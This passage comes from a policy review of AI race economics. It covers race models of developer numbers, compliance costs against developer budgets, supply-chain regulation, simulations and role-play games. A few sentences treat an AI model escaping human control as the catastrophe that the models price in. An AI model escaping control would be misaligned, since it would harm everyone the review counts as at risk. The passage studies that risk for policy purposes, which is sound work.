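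Gan also finds that a race with more developers is more dangerous. An extra developer gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from, and it leads each developer to count a smaller share of the industry's hazard when deciding how fast to go. Both effects raise the threshold for accepting a month of delay.

Gan first assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it leaves out the added risk from having more places where something can go wrong. In a variant of the calculation, each developer adds its own hazard to the total.

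| Developers | Threshold, total hazard fixed | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | Threshold, each adds hazard | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 53% | 7.5% a month | about 34% | about 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% | about 44% | about 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% | about 34% | about 87% |

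The approximate figures are interpolated from Gan's published results. In both versions, the chance of catastrophe is about 20 percentage points lower with two developers than with three. Adding a fourth or fifth developer makes less difference in the first version, because every developer is already putting all available compute into research.

The variant gives a different reason for preferring fewer developers. With five developers, each races less hard than it would with three, since it has only a one-in-five chance of the prize, but the total risk is higher because all five developers' hazards add up. A rule that drove out the fifth developer would make the other four race a little harder but would still lower the total risk.

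In Gan's model, the two remaining developers would not race faster if they bought the departing developer's chips. Their payoffs depend on when they reach AGI, so they would put a smaller share of their resources into research and reach it on the same date. But in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the extra resources would bring AGI sooner and, when there are few developers, also make it safer.

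### Why two developers could be the worst number

Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, each player decides how much to restrict a new technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown level of power it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the danger, since that player would be the first to reach that level.

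A single developer would choose a safe level. With two, each is tempted to go slightly further than the other. With more than two, the temptation shrinks, because a small increase in power is less likely to beat everybody. The cost of being wiped out remains the same however many others die too. In Polborn's worked example, the chance of catastrophe p is:

p = 1 / [1 + N(N + w) / ((N − 1)aw)]

Here w is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and a is how much a stronger technology helps a player win. Suppose w is 0.1, so a player would accept a 1-point rise in the percentage chance of catastrophe for a 10-point rise in the percentage chance of winning. Suppose also that a is 30, so a technology 10 per cent stronger multiplies the odds of beating a rival by about 17. The chance of catastrophe is then 42 per cent with two players, 39 per cent with three and 32 per cent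 with five. If a is 3 instead, the chance with two players is only 7 per cent.

These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, and if a is large enough, it is the only one. Two is the worst number if w is no more than 1, which Polborn considers a mild condition.

The disagreement with Gan is about whether the risks from different developers add up. If an AI model might escape control for reasons specific to its developer, then every developer adds risk and Gan's variant is closer to the truth. If all developers are approaching the same unknown limit, a second AI model at the same level adds little risk, and Polborn's model is closer. Both kinds of danger seem plausible for advanced AI. Polborn's model also has no budgets, so it leaves out the shift of resources from safety to speed in the later paper.

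The model does show that the risk depends on which players leave as well as how many. All players end up equally reckless, at a level set only by the player that most wants to win. Suppose there are three players with a at 30. Two have a w of 0.1, and the third wants to win twice as much. The chance of catastrophe is 56 per cent. It falls to 42 per cent if the third player leaves, but rises to 58 per cent if one of the others does. A fixed compliance cost removes whichever player can least afford it, and that is not necessarily the one that most wants to win.

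### What a small field costs

The race models include the risk of a catastrophe caused by the race but ignore most other effects of market concentration. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a Brookings working paper, that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly even without regulation, because they cost a great deal to train and little to serve. The drawbacks they list include higher prices, concentrated economic power and growing regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who are meant to control it. Because of capture, a rule that reduced the number of developers might then be harder to enforce against those that remained.

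They also warn of systemic risk if much of the economy depends on one model or a few. To compare this with the danger from having many developers, suppose that any model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year and that failures are independent. With one model, there is a 5 per cent chance of a failure that affects everyone. With five models, the chance that at least one fails is 23 per cent, but the chance that all five fail is about one in three million. One developer is therefore safer if a single failure could be catastrophic, as with a model that escapes human control, but five are much safer if a catastrophe would require hospitals, banks and power companies to lose their AI systems all at once.

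Vipra and Korinek accept that concentration could also help safety by easing the pressure to race, but they recommend keeping the market open to new entrants and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. In a UChicago Harris article, Dziuda instead suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. The article also reports that a government project that put safety first could improve outcomes by encouraging private developers to be more careful, so adding a developer doesn't always increase risk.

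A smaller field may also produce less varied safety research. In Gan's model, safety knowledge is a single quantity that each developer builds up for itself, so the others lose no knowledge when a rival leaves. In practice, developers can learn from one another's published work, and a method that one company tries may reveal a flaw that the others missed. The loss would depend on how much safety research the departing company had done and how careful it had been.

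### When only one developer slows down

Now suppose all three of Gan's developers stay in the race, but a rule holds one of them to a low research share and does not apply to the other two.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the rule bound all three | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
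| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down, from 50 to 35 per cent in the strictest case, but they still race each other. Each now has about a one-in-two chance of the prize instead of one in three, and another month's lead is worth about 2.25 per cent of its expected payoff, compared with 2.5 per cent before. The restrained developer's chance of winning falls to about 1 per cent, which would give a company in that position a strong reason to escape the rule.

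Rivals can also speed up. When one developer holds back a little, the others' chances of winning rise. As a developer's chance rises towards a half, it gains more from each further month of lead, but it also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan finds that the fear of loss is stronger, so that rivals slow down, only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each developer's ordinary business value, where N is the number of developers. With two developers this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that value. Gan's calculation puts it at exactly three times, so slight restraint by one developer would not change what the others do. With five, the prize must be worth more than 15 times that value, or the others would go faster if they had compute to spare.

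Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave every firm better off. A legal duty would be more convincing than a voluntary pledge, because the firm could not drop it when a rival caught up. Gan's figures suggest that a common rule would still have a far larger benefit.

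### Leaders, laggards and a rule that closes the gap

A rule with a revenue threshold applies mainly to the leading developers, so it may help smaller ones catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two countries that must decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to use it safely. The country that is behind can either wait until it knows more or cut corners in the hope of winning.

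The laggard's behavior depends on how hostile the two sides are and how far behind it is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A rule that slowed only the leader would then make the race more dangerous by letting the laggard catch up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it is willing to use the technology even while behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard no longer has to cut corners to have a chance.

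Most frontier developers in one country are presumably closer to the moderate case, which suggests that exempting firms just behind the frontier could increase risk. This is consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that competitors cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. A race between the United States and China might be closer to the hostile case, but the model gives no threshold for how hostile the rivals must be for that case to apply.

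Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer does not always reduce the danger. If competitors are avoiding the riskiest versions, improving their safety makes those versions more tempting, and the extra risk-taking can cancel some or all of the benefit.

A leader can also make a deal with a laggard to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while they agree not to build nuclear weapons. In the model, the laggard gives up the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares its other discoveries in return. A cash deal would be harder to sustain because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if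 the leader breaks its promise.

When the rewards for winning are high, though, such a bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather race, and a leader far ahead has no reason to share. A rule that slowed only the leader could make a bargain possible where the gap had been too large, or rule one out by making the gap too small.

### Rules on one part of the supply chain

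Rules can also miss companies that work on the same product at different stages. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety.

In their main example, if the general-purpose developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product has 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.49, the general-purpose developer adds nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist then adds all 0.49 units itself, and the product is less safe than it was without regulation. The general-purpose developer's profit rises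 from 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 lowers its safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the version of their model where safety is the only attribute, there is always some weak minimum on the specialist that lowers safety if both parties get part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety.

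Regulating both parties avoids the problem. If the general-purpose developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. Both would have liked to agree on this without a regulator, but the specialist would have done less once the general-purpose developer had finished its part. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

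The state laws in force or coming into force do not create this problem, because they place their main duties on frontier developers. A law that regulated only the uses of AI could create it. The theoretical model fits catastrophic risk imperfectly, because a specialist who adds safety later cannot prevent harm that an AI system causes during training or inside the company that built it.

### A developer that exits and a developer that relocates

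The number of developers under the rule falls by one whether a developer closes its frontier programme or moves it abroad, but the effects on risk differ. A developer that closes its programme stops adding hazard and gives its rivals less reason to hurry. In Gan's variant, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 55 per cent when three developers become two. If a developer moves abroad and works as before, it adds the same hazard and gives its rivals the same reason to hurry, so the chance remains 75 per cent.

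A developer outside the rules may also take less care. In Gan's model, if it cut safety research from 5 to 1.25 per cent of its compute, its safety learning would slow by a quarter. The chance of catastrophe would then rise to about 79 per cent, even if all three developers kept the same pace. In Polborn's model, the most eager player determines how reckless everyone else is, wherever it is located, and if it moves out of the regulator's reach, nobody can restrain it.

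On Gan's numbers, a rule that drove out one of three developers would reduce risk unless that developer had more than about a four in five chance of relocating. That threshold would be lower if the developer also sped up after relocating, which is likely, since a developer that learns less about safety gains less by waiting. It would also be lower if the developer that left had been more careful than the others.

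## What compliance costs a developer, and whom the cost keeps out

A rule can push a developer out of the race only if complying costs more than the developer expects to gain by staying. Published estimates for frontier AI rules mostly run from tens of thousands of dollars to a few million a year, a tiny expense for the largest developers. For a company a hundredth of their size, the same expense could be enough to keep it out. Waiting for approval can cost a developer of any size far more than the paperwork.

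### Where the estimates come from

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the most detailed estimate. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, published it while negotiators were settling the final text of the EU's AI Act, and used it to argue for stricter rules. It took the toughest draft then on the table, the European Parliament's, and added up three costs for each new model:

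- Internal evaluation would take five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, or €362,500. Larger models would take longer, up to €644,000.
- Outside evaluation would cost between €101,000 and €410,000, including a second attempt after a failed one.
- Documents and a quality-management system would cost €360,000 whatever the model's size.

The total compliance cost is €0.82 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.41 million for one trained with 10^26. The capital needed to build the model rises much faster, from €61 million to €1.99 billion, so the compliance share falls from 1.34 to 0.07 per cent. These shares are slightly understated, because the capital includes the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for later models. Even leaving out all the hardware would raise the share only to between 2 and 3 per cent. The staffing figures are a bigger weakness,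 because no technical standards for such evaluations existed in 2023 and The Future Society relied on interviews and on costs in other regulated industries.

The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for developers of advanced models in the United States. The Commerce Department estimated that complying would take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each, as Rinehart reported in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) for the American Enterprise Institute. Three trade groups replied that this was much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. At $395 an hour, which Rinehart gives as the market rate for contract software engineers, 1,140 hours would cost about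 $450,000.

Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) applies the same method to an early version of the RAISE Act that still required audits. The chatbots estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the same hourly rate, the top figure comes to $1.1 million, probably before the auditor's fee. Chatbots can't see companies' accounts, so these numbers are little better than guesses, but official estimates can be poor too. Rinehart cites a federal review of 200 paperwork estimates, which found one too low by up to $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the law's whistleblower protections.

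*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits at four levels of assurance, gives the most recent audit prices. An audit at the lowest level would take a few weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second level would cost $1 million or more. The top two levels require continuous access to the company and would cost several million dollars a year, but auditors would find the third very difficult today and cannot yet do the fourth. The paper calls these prices loose estimates with very high uncertainty. It recommends the lowest level for every frontier developer and, in the near term, the second for the most advanced developers. The narrower compliance audit that Illinois requires would probably cost near the bottom of the range.

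### The estimates against a developer's budget

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. That is about $4.5 million an hour, so an audit costing $5 million a year would equal little more than an hour of this spending.

Smaller developers spend far less. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed their spending on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with an estimate for OpenAI in 2024. The table uses $5 million for "several million".

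| Yearly compliance cost | Anthropic (about $40 billion at the latest rate) | OpenAI in 2024 ($5 billion) | Z.ai ($216 million) | MiniMax ($141 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | 0.0015% | 0.012% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| $1 million | 0.0025% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| $5 million | 0.013% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

The Anthropic figure includes the compute used to serve customers, while the others cover only research and development. All the figures omit salaries, so the true shares are lower still. A comparison with a single training run would make compliance look more expensive. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. But Denain and Wu find that the final runs behind released models took only 10 to 23 per cent of the three companies' research compute.

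Compliance costs could grow a great deal if the rules expanded. The bank HSBC once estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on complying with financial crime rules, or a quarter of its American business's operating budget (O'Keefe and Frazier, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Even $800 million a year would be only 2 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending at the latest rate.

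### How many firms a market can hold

Economists have a standard model for how many firms can survive in a market. Each of N identical firms decides how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. Let s be the gap between the highest price that any customer would pay and the cost of serving that customer, and let M be the size of the market. In equilibrium, each firm sells Ms/(N + 1) units and makes a profit of s/(N + 1) on each. Its total profit is V/(N + 1)², where V = Ms². An extra firm takes some of the other firms' customers and lowers the price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the same model of competition for companies that build products on an AI model.

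If entering the market costs F, then N firms can survive as long as:

V/(N + 1)² ≥ F

Suppose V is 1,700 and the entry cost, F, is 100. One firm alone would earn 425, two would earn 189 each, three would earn 106.25 each and four would earn 68 each. The market supports three firms, because a fourth could not recover F. If compliance adds 1.34 per cent to F, The Future Society's highest figure, F rises to 101.34 and the market still supports three firms. The third firm drops out only when F passes 106.25, and the second only when F passes 189.

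Whether a 1.34 per cent rise removes a firm depends partly on where V happens to fall. Before the rise, three firms survive when V is at least 1,600 and below 2,500. If V were 1,610, the third firm would earn 100.6, and the rise would remove it. If every value in that range were equally likely, the rise would remove a firm about 2.4 per cent of the time.

The estimates could also be wrong. In the example with V at 1,700, the third firm would leave only if The Future Society's figure were nearly five times too low for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or almost 90 times too low for one trained with 10^26. Large overruns happen. In *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, Wu and Liu (2023) describe a self-driving project in a European city for which their start-up budgeted 20 working days to satisfy the regulator but needed 400, because each answer led to more questions.

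A cost that grows with sales does more damage than a fixed one, because it reduces the profit on every unit. Since V depends on the square of s, a 3 per cent fall in s would remove the third firm, whereas F would have to rise by more than 6 per cent to do the same.

The entry condition applies to a firm that is still deciding whether to enter. A firm that has already trained its model cannot recover all of its training costs, so it leaves only if its profits fail to cover the costs still to come. A modest compliance cost is therefore more likely to keep a newcomer out than to drive an established developer away.

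For frontier AI, V also has to include expected future profits. Anthropic's share prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). A few million dollars in compliance costs is unlikely to deter investors who accept losses that large in the hope of later profits.

### A developer with one hundredth of the budget

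Suppose that smaller developers compete in a separate market for cheaper models, where V is 17 and F is 1, a hundredth of the earlier values. Three firms survive there too, since each earns 1.06, which covers F. The same compliance cost of 1.34 raises F by 134 per cent, to 2.34. Two firms would each earn 1.89, less than F, so only one survives.

Compliance would probably cost less for a smaller model. On The Future Society's figures, compliance for a model with a hundredth of the compute costs 58 per cent as much. F would then be about 1.78, and two firms would survive.

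Wu and Liu simulate the effect on profits for a start-up with revenue of $2 million and a larger company with revenue of $20 million, each with a fixed compliance cost of $200,000 a year. When that cost triples, the start-up's operating margin falls from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent, and the larger company's falls from 22 to 20 per cent. The inputs are invented, and Wu and Liu ran the self-driving start-up in question, so they had an interest in lighter rules, but the arithmetic does not depend on that interest. The simulation shows the same effect as the entry model, at a scale where an extra $400,000 a year is a lot of money.

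### How thresholds exempt smaller developers

Thresholds for compute and revenue spare small companies most of this cost. A company with a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue would earn $163 million, far below the $500 million at which the three state laws impose their fuller duties. The New York law does not count companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

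New York originally defined a large developer by its compute spending. Legislators replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier, stricter California bill set fines of up to 10 per cent of compute cost for a first violation, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A percentage fine grows with the developer's budget, so the fixed cap is a much weaker deterrent for the largest companies.

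A revenue threshold makes compliance costs jump, because a company just above it pays for duties that a company just below it avoids. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, crossing a $500 million threshold would cost a company 1 per cent of its revenue. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows by that much in less than a week, so it has little reason to stay below the threshold.

A compute threshold used alone becomes less accurate over time. O'Keefe and Frazier write that training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the same training run would cost about $35 million by late 2026 and less than $10 million by 2030, so the threshold would cover much smaller companies.

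Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because developers can build equally capable models with less compute and stay under the threshold. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast, combining both trends, that the cost of matching a model at the threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028.

Adding a dollar threshold to a compute threshold keeps small companies from being covered. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 took this approach, applying only to models that met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Capable models trained with less compute would still not be covered. A revenue test can also miss a developer that has raised a lot of money from investors but has few customers. O'Keefe and Frazier describe newer proposals that would instead cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research or compute.

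### When a rule demands a safer model

Most of these estimates cover the cost of documents, tests and auditors. A rule that set a minimum level of safety could cost far more, and Tsoy models the effects of such a rule. In Tsoy's setup, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms for a fee. The model's mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice to a travel agency's customer, cost those firms money. The provider can reduce mistakes by collecting more data for safety training, but each extra batch costs the same and prevents fewer mistakes than the one before.

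In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level below what the provider would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher minimum makes the provider's AI safer. But as the minimum rises, the fees the provider can charge grow more and more slowly while its costs keep climbing. If the minimum is strict enough, the provider loses money and leaves the market. Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy finds no case in which a weak minimum lowers safety. Tsoy gives no dollar figure for the point at which the provider leaves and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk.

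Gan's strictest safety requirement, which raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, gives a rough idea of what compliance costs. A developer would need about 27 per cent more compute to meet it without cutting its other work. If compute made up nearly all of the entry cost in the earlier example, F would rise from 100 to about 127 and the third firm would drop out. Gan assumed that all three stay. Losing one would make the race safer still in Gan's model, but more dangerous in Polborn's.

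Subsidies could keep such a firm in the market. Tsoy finds that paying for part of the provider's safety work raises safety without cutting its profit, though the government has to fund the subsidy. *Certified Safe* suggests using fees from licence applicants to support small and new developers.

### What a month of waiting costs

Delay can cost a developer much more than the paperwork does. A federal environmental impact statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took an average of 1,675 days, or about 4.6 years, according to a 2014 government report that O'Keefe and Frazier cite.

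While a finished model waits for an audit or a licence, its developer loses the sales the model would have added. The developer can still use its chips to serve older models or train the next one. But if a month's wait left even 1 per cent of Anthropic's compute idle, the company would waste about $33 million, more than six times the price of a $5 million audit.

The developer may also lose ground in the race. Suppose that developer A is six months ahead of B, and B is six months ahead of C. With Gan's figure for how much an early lead helps, their chances of winning the prize are:

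| Developer | Nobody waits | Only this developer waits a month | All three wait a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (leader) | 48.9% | 47.0% | 48.9% |
| B | 31.2% | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| C (last) | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.9% |

The leader, A, would lose more money by waiting. If the industry were worth $1 trillion and the prize were half of that, a month's wait would cost A about $9.4 billion and C about $5.8 billion. But C would lose a larger share of its chance of winning, 6 per cent compared with A's 4 per cent. If all three wait a month, the only cost is the month of lost sales and later profits.

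It is hard to make all developers wait equally long. *Certified Safe* notes that companies which submit many products for approval tend to get faster decisions and need less evidence. If A and B waited one month and C waited two, C's chance would fall to 18.7 per cent, the same as if C alone had waited a month. C may also have no older product to sell in the meantime. If a rule applied only to large developers, so that A and B waited a month and C did not, C's chance would rise to 21.1 per cent and the gap would narrow. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a narrower gap can make a race more dangerous.

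Long waits before release would be hardest on companies that publish their models. O'Keefe and Frazier discuss a possible six-month "adaptation buffer", during which developers could not distribute the trained parameters of their most advanced models. An open-weight developer already six months behind the frontier would then release its models a year behind. *Certified Safe* observed in 2024 that no lead in frontier AI had lasted longer than a year.

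### If AI tools do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect AI tools to do much of the compliance work cheaply. The tools could test models for dangerous abilities, search them for flaws, watch for incidents and write the required reports. They could not guard a data centre, shorten a waiting period set by law, or replace people where a rule requires human judgement.

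The savings would matter most to small developers, because the largest already pay proportionally little. In the small market described earlier, cutting the compliance cost of 1.34 by 90 per cent would let two firms survive instead of one. Keeping all three would require a cut of more than 95 per cent. *Frontier AI Auditing* is less confident that audits will become cheaper. Automation would lower their cost, but as models become more dangerous it may be worth using more compute to check them, which could cancel the saving.

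O'Keefe and Frazier propose that laws include an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until software could do most of the compliance work. In their example, a rule on exporting dangerous models would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify which models the rule covered. The tool's false positive and false negative rates could each be no higher than 1 per cent, and it could cost no more than $10,000 per model.

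A trigger of this kind would limit the cost for every company, including those too small to meet a revenue threshold. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that officials would struggle to measure whether a tool was good enough, and that the dangerous abilities might arrive before the tool, so that the rule would start too late.

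## Simulated races, policy games and laboratory experiments

The equilibrium models assume that every developer works out its best choice, which real companies may not do. Researchers have dropped that assumption by simulating developers that copy one another, by asking people to role-play governments and companies, and by having language models or paid volunteers play a simplified race. Most of this work is about slowing down, and much less is about developers leaving the race or moving out of a regulator's reach, because few of the designs allow either.

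### Developers that copy whoever does best

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when players imitate those who earn more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to 100 simulated developers that race in pairs. Each race takes W development steps, and the first to finish wins a prize B. Developers also earn a small income at each step. A safe developer pays for precautions and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

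Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's and tends to switch to the strategy that earned more.

The best strategy depends on the length of the race. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 per step. Over 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so speed matters most. Over a million steps, it is worth only 0.01 per step, so most of a developer's payoff comes from income and safe strategies spread without much help.

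In a short race, if both developers are safe, each earns B/2W a round on average. If both are unsafe, they finish s times sooner but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)sB/2W. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if:

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation does not necessarily lead them there, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against one rival of each kind, a safe developer earns B/2W in total and an unsafe one earns (1 − p)3sB/2W. Safety spreads only if:

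p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. The table applies these formulas but leaves out the small income and cost at each step.

| Chance of a setback | Payoff if all are unsafe (all safe = 100) | What imitation leads to | Effect of compulsory safety on payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | Unsafe | Falls by 17% |
| 60% | 60 | Unsafe | Rises by 67% |
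| 90% | 15 | Safe | None |

Compulsory safety lowers welfare in the first row because it delays the prize and setbacks are too rare to justify the wait. Welfare here means only the developers' earnings. If each setback also cost the public h times the prize, the lower threshold would become (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With h at 10, it would fall from 33 to 3 per cent. The argument against compulsory safety is therefore much weaker for catastrophic risk than for failures that mainly hurt the company responsible.

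In long races, Han and colleagues find that strict monitoring can also lower welfare when setbacks are unlikely, because it discourages useful risk-taking.

They also vary the number of developers in a short race. With more developers, the range in which they choose to be unsafe against their common interest widens, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, which then wins. This is consistent with Gan's view that a crowded race is more dangerous. But the simulation can't show whether regulation would reduce the number of developers, because none of them can go bankrupt or leave.

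### Promises that carry a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) compares two rules in the short race. The first punishes every unsafe developer by slowing it down. The second lets two developers agree in advance to be safe, and only a developer that signs and then cheats can be punished. In the main examples, punishment cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe developer.

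When punishing others takes few resources, the first rule makes developers act safely even where the risk is low and safety reduces their earnings. Under the second rule, most developers decline to sign the safety commitment when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, most sign it, keep it and punish developers that break it. A developer gains nothing by refusing at that level of risk, because a rival that was willing to sign will then cut corners too.

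That response would be a problem in a race with a foreign company that never signs, since the willing developer would then act unsafely too. The agreement also needs an effective penalty. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and cheat. The White House Accord has no legal force, so these results support an enforceable version of it rather than the accord itself. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), a related model of developers and their users, unsafe strategies can also persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak.

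### Paying private regulators

Governments could also license private companies to do the checking. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) add 50 private regulators to a similar race. Each regulator can spend 1 unit on good tools, which catch 60 per cent of unsafe developers, or spend nothing and catch none. Developers see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to be safe. Those caught being unsafe must slow to half the safe speed.

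The government offers regulators 1.2 units per developer, but the scheme fails if it pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe developer. Developers behave safely when their regulator has good tools, so the regulator catches no one and loses the 1 unit it invested. Regulators then stop investing, and developers go back to being unsafe.

The scheme works better if the government pays every regulator and takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe developer. If developers are safe only when their regulator has good tools, a good regulator keeps 0.2 units after its costs, while a poor one keeps nothing because it fails to notice that its developer is unsafe. Good regulators become common, although some still grow complacent and let unsafe behaviour return. If the payment is too generous, regulators invest even where the risk is low and slow developers unnecessarily.

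The government must discover what the regulators missed, which is hard if it lacks their expertise. It must also be able to make every developer hire a regulator, so the model leaves out the possibility that developers relocate. Bova and colleagues accept that large AI companies may plan ahead more and imitate each other less than their model assumes. All these simulations share this weakness, since a handful of frontier developers are not much like a population of 50 or 100 imitators.

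### People playing governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet or Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team divides up its AI research and chooses up to two policy actions. It invents these actions itself and can keep them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

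*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 people. Players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and elsewhere. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Players tried treaties, joint safety research, partnerships between governments and companies, and nationalisation. They rarely prioritised audits. Government teams mostly reacted to problems that new AI products had already caused, and their policies soon became outdated. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

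Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one well-resourced team cheated. In some games, players paused development before the final level of technology, which often prevented a catastrophe. But no team that had reached the final level delayed deploying it because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count the pauses, so how often players stopped racing is unknown.

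If real companies behave like this, regulators cannot rely on their goodwill just before release. A rule that applies earlier in development, or one that companies cannot waive, would be more likely to work.

Evasion was common. In a typical example, a company signed a treaty against advancing AI capabilities and then continued the research in secret. American companies hid their activities from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. The games have little bearing on companies leaving the race, because the teams were fixed from the start and start-ups appeared only as outside events. The number of independent developers fell only when a government took over a company or partnered with one.

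The facilitators did not assign rules to games at random, so the results cannot establish what effect any rule had. The same three people designed the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the analysis, and they had written records of only 17 games. The game also encouraged racing. Teams had victory conditions, the facilitator might secretly ask each party to a treaty whether it wanted to cheat, and players who caused a catastrophe faced no real-world consequences.

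Some games from 2023 onwards included a "policy tree", which reflected newer research on governing frontier AI. The analysis excludes these games, so it provides little evidence about how players would use a ready-made set of regulations.

### Language models as regulators and developers

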